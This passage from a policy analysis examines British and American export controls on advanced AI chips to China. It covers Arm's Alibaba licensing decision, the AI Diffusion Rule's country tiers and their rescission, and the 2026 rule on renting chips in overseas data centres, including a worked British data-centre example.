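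Press accounts differ on which export control kept Arm from licensing its Neoverse V designs to Alibaba. Clarke's *ARM declines to license Neoverse V series to Alibaba* attributes the decision to the US rules of October 2022. Silicon UK's *ARM Refuses To Sell Advanced Chip Designs To Alibaba* cites the Financial Times as reporting that the designs fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Wassenaar is the better explanation, at least for the British side. Britain had no AI chip entry until April 2024, so in 2022 Arm can only have been worried about an older control, and Britain's older dual-use list came mainly from Wassenaar and similar forums. The likely entry is 3E002, which covers technology for developing processor cores that meet any of several performance tests, such as producing more than four 64-bit floating-point results per clock cycle. Arm built its Neoverse V line for performance,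 while its N and E lines prioritise energy efficiency and throughput. The American chip test of October 2022 is a less likely explanation, because its threshold of 4,800 was aimed at graphics processors and similar chips, which do far more arithmetic than a general-purpose processor. American officials could still have refused a licence under their own version of the Wassenaar list.

Arm did license Neoverse V designs to Amazon, which used one in its Graviton3 server chip, and to Nvidia, which used a later one in its Grace processor. The same control list entry applied to all three customers, but Arm expected a different export licensing decision for the Chinese one.

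This is stronger evidence against a country-agnostic practice than anything in the licensing rules, although Arm was predicting what officials would do. The British government did not announce a refusal, and Arm had reasons to be careful, since breaching American law could have cost it far more than the sale was worth. Still, given its experience of export licensing, Arm probably predicted correctly.

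### American requests and American reach

Arm had to consider two governments at once, which makes it hard to tell how much of Britain's policy is its own. The public record of what Washington has asked for is short and general. In the Atlantic Declaration of 8 June 2023, Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden named China and Russia as authoritarian states that challenge international stability. They promised closer cooperation on export controls and on investment in sensitive technology abroad, but set no thresholds and listed no goods.

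In the trade framework of 8 May 2025, the United States offered lower tariffs on British cars, among other things, and both governments said they intended to cooperate on investment security, export controls and the security of telecoms suppliers. The framework is not legally binding. It refers to the "non-market policies" of third countries, which in practice means mostly China, but it does not list any chip or tool for Britain to control.

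The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made a plainer request three days before the framework. Its *Comments to the UK Parliament Foreign Affairs Committee* (2025) urged Britain to join the United States and other willing partners in export controls on China covering AI, semiconductors and other advanced technology. This shows what some people in Washington wanted, but a think tank's submission is not diplomatic pressure.

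Anything beyond this is inference. American officials may well have asked for more in private, and tariffs give them a way to apply pressure. At the June 2026 hearing Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the trade committee, said American tariffs were on their way because Britain had been too slow to act against forced labour. Bryant disagreed, and said the Americans had told Britain otherwise because of its Modern Slavery Act. The exchange was not about chips, but it shows a British minister and a committee chair judging a British law by whether Washington would penalise it. Madders asked whether closer relations with China put other relationships at risk. Bryant compared trade policy to a Rubik's cube, in which a twist to suit one country means a twist in the other direction for another.

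The British chip controls seem more like the result of a negotiation among several governments, the largest being the United States, than a response to American instructions. Britain's chip test is looser than the American one, and Britain introduced controls on quantum computers earlier. If Washington had dictated the British controls, they should be closer to its own.

Britain's treatment of Huawei is a useful comparison because the sequence of events is public. American officials spent more than a year urging Britain to keep Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks. In January 2020 the British government refused and allowed the company a limited role. In May, BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to chips made abroad for Huawei. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then concluded that it could no longer be confident in Huawei's products, since the company would have to find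 other chips. In July ministers reversed their decision and ordered all Huawei equipment out of the 5G networks by the end of 2027. Bryant told MPs in 2026 that removing Huawei had been costly but right.

American lobbying had failed in that case, but an American rule succeeded within two months by changing the consequences of a British decision. For chips, too, such rules probably matter more than any request to London, because American law can still apply to an Nvidia chip once it is in Britain.

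### What the two sides want

Few people in the British debate oppose export controls on China outright. Even the China-Britain Business Council (CBBC), whose members trade with China, accepts them. In its submission to the trade committee, CBBC (2026) argued that Britain will need to work with China to develop industries such as renewable energy, batteries and robotics, where Chinese technology now leads. It wanted Britain to stay open to trade and investment with clear economic benefits, and to protect sensitive sectors through investment screening, export controls and data protection. ITIF would apply such controls to far more technology and coordinate them with Washington.

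MPs have complained more about how the government organises its work on economic security. The trade committee reviewed Britain's arrangements in 2025 and judged them unfit for the future. In a Commons debate on 5 February 2026, a committee member called for a statutory regime, a minister for economic security and a dedicated centre within government (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Byrne told Bryant in June that companies cannot see how departments weigh trade against security. They therefore take on the risk themselves and pull back from business the government might have allowed. Arm's decision about Alibaba could be an example, though Arm may equally have been right that the government would have refused.

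Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, suggested a traffic-light system to show companies which dealings with China were safe, risky or forbidden. Bryant thought it "might be useful, but it might be unachievable". He said ratings would go out of date, and the government would not want to publish some of the most sensitive areas. Joseph added that a fixed framework could be too rigid. Lewis Neal, Britain's trade commissioner for China, said most British companies he dealt with there already understood their legal duties, including export controls.

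Bryant and Joseph have a point about rigidity, since Nvidia designed the H800 around the American thresholds. A government that keeps its reasoning private is harder to evade. But Britain also publishes exact thresholds, so companies can design around them, while those whose products cross them have to guess how the government will decide their applications.

### The report of November 2026

The committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, recommended the traffic lights anyway. Its report, *China and the UK economy* (2026), was published on 2 November, after Andy Burnham had become prime minister on 20 July. It opens with a chapter titled "The Government has no operational China framework". The committee found that ministers had resumed close relations with China, including the first visit by a British prime minister in eight years, without finishing the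 audit or publishing a strategy. They had stated priorities but not turned them into rules. As examples of the result, the committee cited the emergency takeover of British Steel from its Chinese owners and the unexplained decision to stop Ming Yang, a Chinese manufacturer, from supplying wind turbines.

Britain's trade with China is worth about £140 billion a year, roughly 7 per cent of its total trade. The committee asked the government to sort this trade into three zones, and did not call for a break with China. A red zone would contain a small number of capabilities that Britain must keep for itself or develop with allies, and would be closed to Chinese trade and investment. An amber zone would allow business with safeguards, and a green zone would allow it freely. The committee also wanted ministers to do more to stop sensitive technology and data from being transferred to China.

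Alencar (2026) reports in *Labour’s stance on China prioritises ‘politeness over security’* that officials from the industry body techUK told the committee that AI and semiconductor companies could benefit from clearer rules. Those rules could also be stricter. If ministers put advanced chips in the red zone, Britain would have a published policy against selling them to China in particular. The policy would then no longer be country-agnostic, even if the chip entries still applied to every destination.

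Byrne presented the plan as a way to keep decisions in British hands. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Government has failed to deliver on China promises, says BIST Committee* (2026), he warned that Britain's relationship with China might otherwise be "shaped for us in Washington or Beijing". His argument for independence leads to firmer limits on China, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side of a debate about following the United States. *UK parliamentary committee seeks China trade curbs, tariff preparations* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who said that a flexible approach would serve Britain better, and that restrictions could shut British companies out of the opportunities their own government was seeking.

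The Burnham government's stated position is close to its predecessor's. On 16 September 2026 the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore, asked about the government's policy on engagement with China, replied that Britain was cooperating "where we can" while "acting firmly" to protect national security and economic resilience. His answer, in UK Parliament's *China* (2026), does not mention chips or export controls. The government does not appear to have replied yet to the November report. By convention it has two months to do so, until early January 2027.

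## Where did the AI Diffusion Rule place the UK, and which US rules reach it now?

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put Britain in the top tier of a worldwide licensing system, so British companies could buy advanced American chips without a cap on numbers. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rule that rescinded it also restricts renting chips to Chinese companies, including chips in British data centres.

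### The top tier

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. Until then, exporters needed licences for advanced chips mainly when the buyer was in China or another country of concern, or had its headquarters in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export these chips to any destination. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to cover the same destinations, so a chip made in Taiwan for a customer in Manchester came under US law.

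BIS also created a new control on model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took 10^26 operations or more. BIS exempted any closed model no more capable than the best model with published weights. The control would have applied to a British developer who trained a covered model on controlled chips.

BIS then eased these requirements country by country. Britain was one of 18 allies in the top tier. A company could buy chips under a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization if it was located in one of these countries and had its headquarters in one of them or in the United States.

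To use the exception, the buyer had to sign a certificate promising not to resell the chips to companies from outside the top tier, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a controlled model. The buyer also had to comply with existing US bans on particular users and uses. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving chips with a combined TPP of 253 million, or about 16,000 Nvidia H100s. A Swiss bank's data centre in London could not have used the exception, because Switzerland was not in the top tier.

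A British company that wanted to build data centres abroad could apply to become a "universal validated end user", a status that gave it a single authorisation to build anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists the conditions. They include checks on ownership, staff and suppliers, and compliance with FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. The company also had to give BIS 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site.

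BIS let such a company place no more than 25 per cent of its computing power outside the top-tier countries and the United States, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of those other countries. A British firm with 100,000 H100s could have installed 25,000 of them in countries like India and Brazil, but it would have had to spread them over at least four countries. BIS also required American companies to keep half of their computing power in the United States, but it did not require British firms to keep any share in Britain.

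Most of the world, including India, Poland and Switzerland, was in the middle tier. BIS capped each country at a total TPP of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and could double the cap for governments that gave security assurances. Companies that passed a security review got separate, larger allowances. China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo formed the bottom tier, where BIS kept its presumption of denial.

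### What the placement shows

BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. A country's government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the shared interests of the United States and its allies. Neither criterion mentions controls on China that match the American ones.

The list of countries suggests that BIS did not require matching chip controls for the top tier, even as a way to prevent diversion. EU members work from a common dual-use list, yet BIS put Belgium and Ireland in the top tier and Poland and Austria in the middle one. Britain had introduced a chip control nine months before the rule, but CSIS's survey had found almost no China-wide chip controls among US allies. BIS may have considered how well each government enforces its laws, how large its AI industry is,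 or how close it is to Washington, but it published no assessment of individual countries.

The AI Diffusion Rule put Britain in the same tier as the Netherlands and Japan, even though they had joined the 2023 understanding on chipmaking tools and Britain had not. The shared tier is weak evidence about whether Washington valued Dutch and Japanese cooperation, because BIS had no higher tier to offer them.

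The December 2024 rule is a better test because it dealt with chipmaking tools, the subject of the 2023 understanding. Britain again got the same treatment as the Netherlands and Japan. All three were among the 33 countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally exempted from its two new foreign direct product rules. BIS based the exemption on membership of forums such as Wassenaar and on the authority to control the key tools. Britain had that authority under its 2002 act, whether or not it had used it for a particular tool.

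BIS exempted Britain by name, so Britain did not need the separate exemption for countries with equivalent controls. It might not have qualified for that exemption, because BIS defined "equivalent" as listing the same tools and applying the same licence review policy, and Britain's 2024 entries left out lithography and deposition tools.

Britain's exemption covers foreign-made tools shipped from Britain, unless the exporter is headquartered in China. A British toolmaker would still need an American licence to send certain tools from a plant in Malaysia to Chinese factories that BIS had singled out on the Entity List, or to transfer those tools to such a factory from another user inside China.

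BIS seems to have ranked allies differently for AI chips and chipmaking tools. Britain was in the top tier for chips and on the exempt list for tools. South Korea and Taiwan were in the top tier for chips but not on the exempt list, while Poland and Switzerland were on the exempt list but only in the middle tier for chips.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

Exporters were to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but industry and allied governments had objected to it. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, told enforcement officials not to apply it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). However, the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

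This caused confusion about an older control. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if they were going to a third country. BIS had moved most of this requirement into the Diffusion Rule, and CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes uncertainty over whether it had lapsed with the rest of the rule.

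On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters had needed an American licence all along to supply advanced AI chips to a Chinese cloud company's data centre outside China, such as one in London. Data centres that had already received chips without a licence could keep using them until BIS gave further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).

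The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out. A British-owned company can now generally buy H100s for its own use without a US licence, but the chips remain subject to US law after they arrive.

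BIS also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Britain is not on this list, but the commerce secretary can add countries to it. BIS warned that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that they could face consequences including import restrictions and new licence requirements. This is a more specific threat than anything in the 2025 UK-US trade framework, although BIS did not direct it at Britain.

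### A British data centre with a Chinese customer

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act to close this gap, and the law firm Freshfields thought it might pass on its own or as part of the annual defence bill.

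BIS has now narrowed the gap by regulation. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, "wherever located", that will give a company headquartered in China access to a TPP of more than 12 million (about 760 H100s). The rule also covers companies headquartered in Macau or in other countries under a US arms embargo.

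Suppose a British company has 2,000 H100s in Leeds, which it bought without any plan to serve Chinese customers. The London subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer rents 500 of them. At 15,800 each, their combined total processing performance (TPP) is 7.9 million, so the British company needs no American licence.

The customer then asks for 300 more chips at the company's site in Manchester. If the two sites share resources and balance work between them as one system, BIS counts them together as linked data centres. The total is then 800 × 15,800, or 12.6 million, so the customer can't use the extra chips without a US licence. The data centre's owner or operator could have to get it, even if neither took part in the original export. The licence is required despite the customer's London address because its ultimate parent is Chinese. BIS would decide the application case by case.

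The British chip controls would not apply in this example, because the chips never leave the country. American law restricts the sale even though both companies are in England.

If the company had already been renting out all 800 chips before BIS published the rule, it would have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a business that needs to keep buying new chips. Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements are contestable. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

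BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent the same 800 chips for that purpose without a licence.

The threshold is low compared with what BIS thinks it takes to train a leading model. BIS estimated in the Diffusion Rule that a cluster one generation behind the most advanced had a TPP of 633 million in early 2025, more than fifty times the new limit. The new rule will therefore cover many customers that could not train a leading model on the chips they rent, though they might be able to run one.

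### Easier sales to China, but not from Britain

Ten months before it tightened the rules on renting, BIS made it easier to sell some chips to China itself. A change published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January introduced case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, and BIS gave AMD's MI325X as another example. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, based on AMD's published speed, so BIS probably set the limit of 21,000 with that chip in mind.

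An exporter qualifies only if the chip was already on sale in the United States and selling it to China will not delay American orders. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The easing covers only exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips re-exported to China from other countries, and for Chinese-headquartered companies that want to install them outside China. Under American law, an H200 in a British warehouse is therefore harder to sell to China than an identical one in California. A Chinese company is also more likely to get approval to rent H200s in Britain than to own them there.

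Few chips seem to have reached China under the new policy. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped", according to House committee records reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The approvals began the month before BIS published the change. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Stanciuc's *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Kessler had pushed staff to approve these exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections.

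Much of the resistance came from China, whose government approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August and decides on imports case by case. James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that this was too late for Nvidia because Chinese-made chips had already taken the market. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite having American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). BIS did not list the January policy among its rescissions that month, so the policy appears to remain in force, with little trade under it.

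The American easing did not require Britain to change its own list. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and a 900-gigabyte-per-second link, so it exceeds both of Britain's 2024 thresholds. If those thresholds still apply, a company sending an H200 from Britain to China needs a British licence as well as an American one. For now, the American presumption of denial is likely to stop the sale even if Britain grants a licence. Britain's decision would matter much more if BIS extended the easing to re-exports, but a British refusal would not stop the same buyer from ordering directly from the United States.

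BIS left the H200 on its control list and changed only how it reviews licence applications. British officials could likewise become more or less lenient towards China without amending any regulations, and exporters might learn of the change only from decisions on their own applications.
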